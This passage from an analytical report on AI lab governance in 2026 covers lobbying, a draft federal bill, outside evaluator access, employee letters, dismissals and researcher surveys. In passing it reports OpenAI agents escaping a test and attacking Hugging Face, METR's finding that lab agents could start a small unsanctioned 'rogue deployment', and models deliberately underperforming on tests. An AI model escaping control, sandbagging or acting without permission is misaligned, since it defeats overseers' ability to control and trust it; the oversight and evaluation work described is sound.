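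Google and Meta have lobbied partly through trade associations. The Future of Life Institute records that a group to which both belong opposed SB 315, and that another group representing Google opposed SB 53. An association speaks for many companies, so its position is weaker evidence of a member's views than the member's own statements. But Google DeepMind also opposed SB 1047 directly, while Hassabis was calling for the world to take AI risk as seriously as climate change. Meta opposed the same bill, but this was consistent with what its leaders were saying at the time. Musk supported SB 1047, but xAI has taken no public position on most later bills.

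Election spending shows a sharper division. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, helped found Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes what it calls burdensome regulation, including mandatory safety tests before release. The institute reports that the group has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any such committee, so this is evidence about one of its leaders more than about the company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported Anthropic's donation to a group on the other side. Both labs talk about slowing down together, but their leaders have been linked to opposing campaigns over laws that could require it.

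### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In June, Amodei had proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models and that the government be able to block any that failed. Safety advocates had expected the draft to be close to that proposal, but many thought it was much weaker.

Hashim compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act sets licensing requirements for these evaluators, but Anthropic's draft lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

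Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

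The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and SB 315, which Anthropic had endorsed. It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would not give the Commerce Department power to set stricter standards later. Hashim says its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research are better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

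Anthropic had some reason to distrust officials' discretion. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of release, citing national security. A company with that experience could sincerely want both strict safety rules and a judge to check how officials use them. That would explain the court's role, but not why evaluators should certify themselves.

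Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law and called its language on state laws "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak draft lowers the starting point for negotiation. The criticism seems fair, because if a federal law leaves dangerous models hard to block and prevents states from filling the gap, the labs would still have to rely on each other's promises.

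### What a broken promise does to the next one

One broken promise could greatly reduce a rival's trust in a lab. Suppose the rival thinks the lab is equally likely to be reliable, keeping 90% of its promises, or opportunistic, keeping 20%. To the rival, the chance that the lab will keep its first promise is then 55%. If the lab breaks that promise, the chance that it is reliable falls from 50% to 11%, and the chance that it will keep its next promise falls from 55% to 28%.

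In the two-lab game, a rival with an expected loss of *d* = 1.5 from one fast lab needs 50% confidence for caution to be the better choice, so a single broken promise would be enough to make it race. If *d* were 1.8, it would need only 20% confidence and would stay cautious after a broken promise. Broken promises do the most damage between labs that are only moderately worried.

Withdrawing a promise before it comes due is weaker evidence of bad faith than breaking it. Anthropic changed its policy openly, and a rival could take that as honesty about what the company would do. Rivals can also see that Anthropic has kept promises at some expense. Earlier in 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. That refusal was a costly signal, but it concerned a customer's use of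 the model rather than the pace of development, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop training a model while a rival continued.

The weakened pledges haven't stopped labs from working together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed a common standards body later in 2026, and companies kept making new commitments, including the White House accord of September 2026. Such talks require little trust because each company can easily leave. A pause requires much more. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing in June 2026, and Google DeepMind's Hassabis had said he would support a pause, but none of the three companies committed to moving first.

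## How outside researchers get access to the labs

Auditors who rely on published documents, as Wang and colleagues did, can't see what a lab keeps private. Researchers can learn more if the lab lets them test unreleased models, read internal records or work in its offices. Such access also matters for cooperation between labs. A lab deciding whether to slow down needs to know what its rivals are doing, and it may trust an outside evaluator's account more than a competitor's.

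### Five kinds of access

| Access | What a researcher can learn | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | How the released product behaves | Unreleased models, full reasoning and nearly everything about training |
| Research interface | How a model behaves with fewer safeguards, or what it writes while reasoning | Any feature it hasn't agreed to provide |
| Testing before release | Whether a new model has dangerous abilities before the public can use it | Time, background information and sometimes permission to publish |
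| Internal documents | What evidence lies behind the company's own claims about risk | Records the researcher doesn't know to ask for |
| Embedded evaluator | How the company trains, monitors and uses its models from week to week | Whatever the contract leaves out, and much of the evidence when the evaluator publishes |

A company's safeguards can hide what a model would do without them, so testing only the public version may underestimate the danger. To address this, OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some safeguards on their own models when they tested each other's in 2025.

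Open-weight models are hard to place in the table. Researchers can remove the safeguards from one and study its internal activity, which even some embedded evaluators can't do with a closed model. DeepSeek's leaders say almost nothing about catastrophic risk, but the internals of its published models are easier to examine than those of models from Anthropic, which often warns about it. Researchers can't learn from a downloaded model what went wrong during training or what the company is building next.

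### Testing before release

Two government bodies do much of this testing: the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. METR and Apollo Research are the best-known non-profit testers. Responding to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named all four as testers and said outside assessors had received both early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates.

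Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so their staff don't depend on the labs for money, though they do need the labs' cooperation. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that the company fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Both sides gain from work like this, and the company gets free expert testing.

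OpenAI set out its terms for outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign confidentiality agreements. Some receive models with fewer safeguards, and others can read the model's full reasoning, which may reveal that it is deliberately performing badly on a test. OpenAI offers all of them payment, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results.

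The right to publish is much weaker. OpenAI reviews and approves testers' publications, and says it does so to protect confidential information and check facts. But the contract excerpts it released don't limit its reasons for refusing. The excerpts also make the contract's terms confidential, so a tester who signed it might not be free to explain why a report never appeared.

Testers often have only a few weeks. In April 2025 METR said it had tested o3 and o4-mini in a relatively short time, using only simple software to help them act as agents. It said more effort would probably have produced higher scores. Its results were therefore closer to a minimum estimate of the models' abilities than to a measure of their limits.

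Anthropic gave METR 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. METR could see the model's reasoning and ran a few tests of its ability to do AI research (METR, 2026). But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR took no payment. It drafted a summary for publication, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final text. The published summary doesn't show what Anthropic changed.

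Testing a model with its safeguards off carries risks. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by outsiders. The British institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the model's underlying ability. Another tester, Irregular, had intended to keep its tests isolated. Companies may point to such incidents when they refuse deeper access, although OpenAI's agents had escaped from one of the company's own tests that July.

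### Testing without a contract

A researcher who tests a public model without the company's permission doesn't need its approval to publish, but has less legal protection. Many safety tests require getting around a model's safeguards, which companies' terms of service usually forbid. The company can close the researcher's account and end the project.

American researchers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers, and about copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. That policy clearly covers someone looking for a way into a company's servers, but it is less clear whether it covers someone checking if a chatbot will explain how to make a poison. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing. In October 2024 the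 US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A legal safe harbour would protect these researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. An independent body or a fair appeals process would decide who qualifies for the technical safe harbour. Hundreds of people signed a letter in support.

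Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already accepted part of the idea by promising not to pursue people who reported conventional security flaws. But Anthropic and Meta kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith, which gives little assurance to a researcher whose findings would embarrass them. Companies have reason to be cautious, because a criminal looking for bomb instructions can claim to be a researcher, and their activity on the company's servers may look the same at first.

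A company's promise would also protect researchers only from that company. If a researcher's test led a model to break into another firm's computers, that firm could still sue. The accidents in the summer of 2026 show that this risk is real, and only legislation could fully address it.

### Reading a company's evidence

When a lab concludes that its model is safe enough, outsiders can check the argument only if they see the evidence behind it. METR has done this several times with Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work (METR 2026). Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version. Anthropic said four of them were intellectual property. METR agreed about three but thought the fourth was only commercially sensitive. METR judged that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without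 significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated AI research and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too broad to learn much about risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, and recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers.

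METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected the danger to grow within months.

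The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements. But METR said the pilot did not provide "robust accountability". Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and the public might never have known that it had taken part. The companies could also redact private information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies, though a rival lab would have found them useful.

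Reviewers of documents also have to trust that the documents are honest and complete. In a 2025 review, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and acknowledged that its methods would not stop a developer determined to deceive it. This is a strong reason to let evaluators see the records and talk to staff themselves.

### Amodei's commitment and the example of banks

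An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing access to a lab, similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving evaluators this access, as the first of three steps towards slower development. Amodei wanted them to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. He called this step the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and said Anthropic would take it whether or not others did.

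Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees. The comparison explains the job well, because a supervisor in the building can notice problems that never reach a written report. But a bank supervisor has legal powers to demand records and order changes. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff to do the job.

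The objection is right that METR has no authority to stop Anthropic from training a model. But METR can publish its conclusions, whereas bank supervisors usually keep their findings confidential. A rival trying to judge whether Anthropic is really slowing down may find a public report more useful than a private order.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR was already working inside Anthropic when Amodei made the commitment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

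Anthropic widened the arrangement in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that their access was nearly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

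In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) emphasised that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can remove confidential evidence, and it used this power heavily on the first results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier progress had looked slower than it was, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

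Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's reason is good if it is true. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, information about a rival's capability can increase the danger. An evaluator can partly solve this problem by telling rivals whether a lab is keeping a promise without revealing how the lab builds its models. But the rivals must then trust the evaluator's judgement, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

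In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it. If an agreement required labs to slow down at such a threshold, someone would have to judge whether a model had crossed it, and the lab itself would have a strong reason to decide that it hadn't yet.

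### What OpenAI did with its promise

Altman answered Amodei on 12 September, calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and writing that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and the interpretability company Goodfire.

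Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research said that a team of six would work under "scoped rules of access" for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce said outright in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. The table compares these two projects with METR's at Anthropic.

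| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Broad risk assessment | Whether models try to subvert control in training, testing and internal use | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can redact private information | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

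The rules also restrict what Apollo can publish from interviews. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. An employee's account of a serious problem might therefore have little effect on the public report if no document supports it.

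Transluce negotiated some useful protections for its pilot with OpenAI. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can appeal to that committee if OpenAI's executives won't settle a dispute. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI must approve the people who take part.

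METR's part may be the most informative. OpenAI plans to let METR look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR would choose its own priorities within agreed limits. It would then have worked inside two rival labs, which could make it easier to judge both by the same standard.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act. He thought OpenAI had plausibly met its looser promise under the White House accord, in which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's announcement cited that accord, not Altman's reply to Amodei.

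After two months, OpenAI had arguably kept Altman's promise in part. A first phase can build toward full access, and Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with a broader assessment. But the details aren't settled, and the pilot ends in January, so it can't verify whether OpenAI slows down after that.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't seem to have announced comparable evaluators by early December, though Google and Meta had given METR access to internal models earlier in the year. METR lists both as companies it has piloted risk assessments with, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, but doesn't list SpaceXAI.

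### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a lab's money may hesitate to criticise that lab. METR therefore accepts no funding from AI companies, and no donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. However, it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, which it would have to replace if a company stopped providing it.

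Other evaluators have closer financial ties. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but its plan with Accenture is hard to reconcile with that rule. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and correct training. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work, and cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

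Companies also fund outside researchers. In December 2023 OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling very capable AI, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is of similar size. Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* described a 2024 programme in which Anthropic would pay outside developers to create tests of advanced AI. Such grants can produce honest and useful work, but the company chooses which questions to fund, and it is unlikely to fund a study of whether it should stop building frontier models.

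Outside researchers can depend on the labs for more than money. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to refuse the job. METR could also lose its access to the companies. It said in its report on the four companies that its work relies on good relationships with them, and that this affected which redactions it challenged.

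METR's experience with Anthropic is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a lab and still work with it. METR published its harsh verdict on Anthropic's report in May, and by August it was working inside the company. Another lab might respond differently. Anthropic itself notes that there is no settled system for funding this work. Every lab could pay into a fund that an independent body distributes, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is assessing for income. Access would still need protection, and in November Amodei proposed writing embedded evaluators into law.

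### What leads a company to grant access

A company's public concern about catastrophe is a poor predictor of whether it gives outside researchers basic access. Meta's leaders were much less worried than Anthropic's, but Meta gave METR access to its best internal model in the same pilot as Anthropic and on similar terms. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, but his AI company wasn't part of that pilot. Public concern is a better predictor of the deepest access, since Anthropic, the company that warns most, was the first to provide it and gave evaluators the most.

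The escape of OpenAI's agents in July probably sped up a move toward outside access that had already begun. After escaping, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei gave the escape and the faster pace of AI progress as the two reasons for his September plan, and METR arrived at Anthropic three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the escape. But the four-company pilot took place months before the escape, and OpenAI had been giving outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4.

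Law has played a smaller part so far. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, and the European Union's code of practice calls for signatories to use independent evaluators in many cases, but neither gives evaluators a place to work inside a lab. The White House accord may have influenced OpenAI more, since the company cited it, but that accord was voluntary.

Altman's reply to Amodei is better evidence that one leader's statement can influence a rival. He named Amodei, adopted the same commitment and used nearly the same words, all on one day, so a common cause such as the July escape can't explain the whole response. Amodei's offer was also specific enough to copy, unlike a general warning. OpenAI was slower to act on the promise and provided a lower level of access, perhaps because Altman gave up nothing by matching Amodei's statement, while the company could lose a good deal by opening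 its training records to outsiders.

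## What staff and researchers say

Employees see much more of a lab than an outside evaluator does. Since 2024, some have given their views of their labs in open letters, resignation posts and surveys. But people who sign a letter or resign in public are not a random sample of the workforce, so their statements are better evidence of what some insiders believe than of how many believe it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

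In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

Weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, according to the New York Post (2024), and The Hill reported that six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to do four things:

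- drop agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

The signatories listed risks as severe as human extinction and noted that AI companies had acknowledged these risks. Warnings from the companies' leaders helped the signatories' case, because a company that has described its own technology as potentially catastrophic can't easily dismiss its employees' fears as unreasonable. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record.

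If OpenAI's old terms meant that departing staff could lose a lot of money by speaking out, their silence before May 2024 doesn't show that they were content. A rival trying to judge OpenAI's intentions in those years would have heard mostly from people who still worked there.

### Who signed the pacing statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories on the first day (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later recorded 1,324.

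The table uses figures from the evening of 28 July, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Only Meta's figure comes from elsewhere, a copy of the list made the same day.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of staff | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
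| Google | 199 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |

The shares are rough estimates because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Google's share is probably too high, since it seems to be based on signatories from all of Google but a staff total for DeepMind alone.

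Amodei was the only chief executive of a leading lab among the prominent first-day signatories. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company. Mowshowitz found the absence of Musk's company conspicuous.

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the statement as OpenAI's. They may have been more worried, but signing was also safer for them because their chief executive had signed. The organisers may have reached more people at Anthropic. About a quarter of all signatories withheld their names, which suggests that many people who agreed with the statement saw some risk in saying so publicly.

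Zhao's signature is harder to explain as loyalty to an employer. Less than two weeks before Zuckerberg published his essay arguing against delays, Zhao wrote that AI was progressing at a rate society might not be ready for. A chief executive's public position evidently doesn't determine what a lab's senior scientists will say.

The signatories also disagreed with each other. In their comments, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. The number of signatures therefore measures support for having the option to slow down, and fewer people would probably have voted to use it.

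Mowshowitz thought the careful wording made so many signatures possible. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, thought it hid the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would start a joint statement by praising the commute. Both can be right, because rivals and governments would have learned more about each signatory's beliefs from a blunter text, but fewer influential senior people might have signed it.

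Some comments show leaders' public statements influencing staff, or at least making it safer for them to speak. Two signatories cited Hassabis, and one of them did so to argue that support for being able to slow down was already respectable. An OpenAI employee began by quoting the company's view that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, and then agreed with it.

### What a resignation can show

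Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 is the best-known safety resignation because he gave a checkable reason, that OpenAI had not given his team the resources it promised. Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with him, left the same week but made no public complaint. John Schulman left for Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment, and wrote that he was not leaving because OpenAI failed to support such research. Only Leike accused the company of anything, so counting all three departures against it would be misleading. Leike and Schulman later signed the pacing statement.

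People also leave labs that publicly express concern about catastrophic risk. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September drew the most attention. He had spent three years researching how to train models, mostly at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

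Coxon's resignation cost him money, which makes him more believable. He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing by making Anthropic's technology sound powerful (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company too.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would later, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Although his resignation is good evidence that he was frightened, it is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic had done anything wrong. It also doesn't show what the company's roughly 5,500 other employees think, since people who are satisfied with their employer rarely say so publicly.

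Two colleagues who stayed added to his account. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people may be more worried because they know more, but Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its most senior staff were unusually worried from the start. Neither man published figures on his colleagues' views.

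In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. That is much better evidence than one resignation, although people who talk to reporters are also self-selected.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that the chief executives called for a slowdown after Coxon's warning. The warning could therefore have influenced them, and a post with that reach would have been hard to ignore. But Nolan also reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had published a post the Sunday before Coxon resigned, in which he favoured voluntary steps by the labs to slow down and binding rules for all of them. Coxon may have affected the timing of the chief executives' statements more than their views.

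### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI was fairly tolerant of dissent until the autumn of 2026. On 10 September Mikita Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni and Korbak had led the 2025 joint paper on models' written reasoning.

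Three weeks later OpenAI dismissed both of them and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang. The company said they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures, including in work with an external organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). The three denied wrongdoing. They told Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

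Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the three researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A lab needs some control over its secrets, particularly when a leak could help someone build or misuse a dangerous model. Many OpenAI staff publicly criticised the company that month and kept their jobs, which fits the company's account better than the researchers'.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could still discourage cooperation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes an open letter in which the three researchers wrote that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal until then. Safety researchers at a lab talk to outside evaluators frequently, and often informally. If they no longer know what they are allowed to say, they will probably say less.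 OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators six weeks later, so informal contact may have been shrinking even as official access grew.

### What surveys of researchers find

Surveys can reach people who would not sign a letter or resign. The best-known estimates of catastrophic risk come from AI Impacts, a research group that polls researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. In its 2022 survey, 738 people replied, about 17% of those it contacted. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. When asked about the chance of this happening because humans could not control advanced AI, the typical respondent said 10%.

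The two answers can't both be right, because a catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more likely than all kinds together. Naming a cause apparently made the danger easier to imagine. The figures are good evidence that many researchers don't consider the risk negligible, but a five-percentage-point difference between groups or years may reflect only how the question was worded.

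A larger survey by University College London gives a very different impression. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by other misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and job losses at 7%.

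| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors at machine-learning conferences | Probability of extinction or similar from AI | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same survey | Probability of the same outcome from loss of control | Median 10% |
| University College London | Over 4,000 AI researchers | What one thing worries you most? | 3% named existential risk |

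The title of Intelligibberish's article overstates the result, because the question allowed only one answer. A researcher who puts a 5% chance on extinction might still name misinformation because it is already happening. In the London survey, few researchers ranked extinction first, but the AI Impacts surveys suggest that many would not rule it out.

Both kinds of survey have drawn criticism for their framing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had taken money from funders who campaign on existential risk, and that some researchers suspected the funding had influenced its questions. People who often think about extinction may also be more willing to answer a long questionnaire about it. Open questions have the opposite weakness, because respondents mention whatever is on their minds and their answers vary so widely that even the top worry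 in the London survey drew only 11%.

Wording can't explain all the disagreement. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero. Much of the gap comes from different expectations about the technology. LeCun doubts that current designs will lead to superhuman systems. Michael Tontchev, a safety engineer at Meta who signed the pacing statement, expects such systems within 3 to 10 years and thinks the means of controlling them won't be ready. People who expect slow progress can expect engineers to fix problems as they appear, but those who expect AI to automate its own development see little time for that.

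None of these surveys sampled the staff of frontier labs, who know about unreleased models but also chose to work there. The closest available evidence is a poll by the marketing agency Movchan. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers polled had kept quiet in a meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted and 40% fear of losing equity. A marketing agency has an interest in striking numbers, and "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of a few labs. The poll therefore does little more than show that a proper survey is worth running.

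### Do worried labs attract worried researchers?

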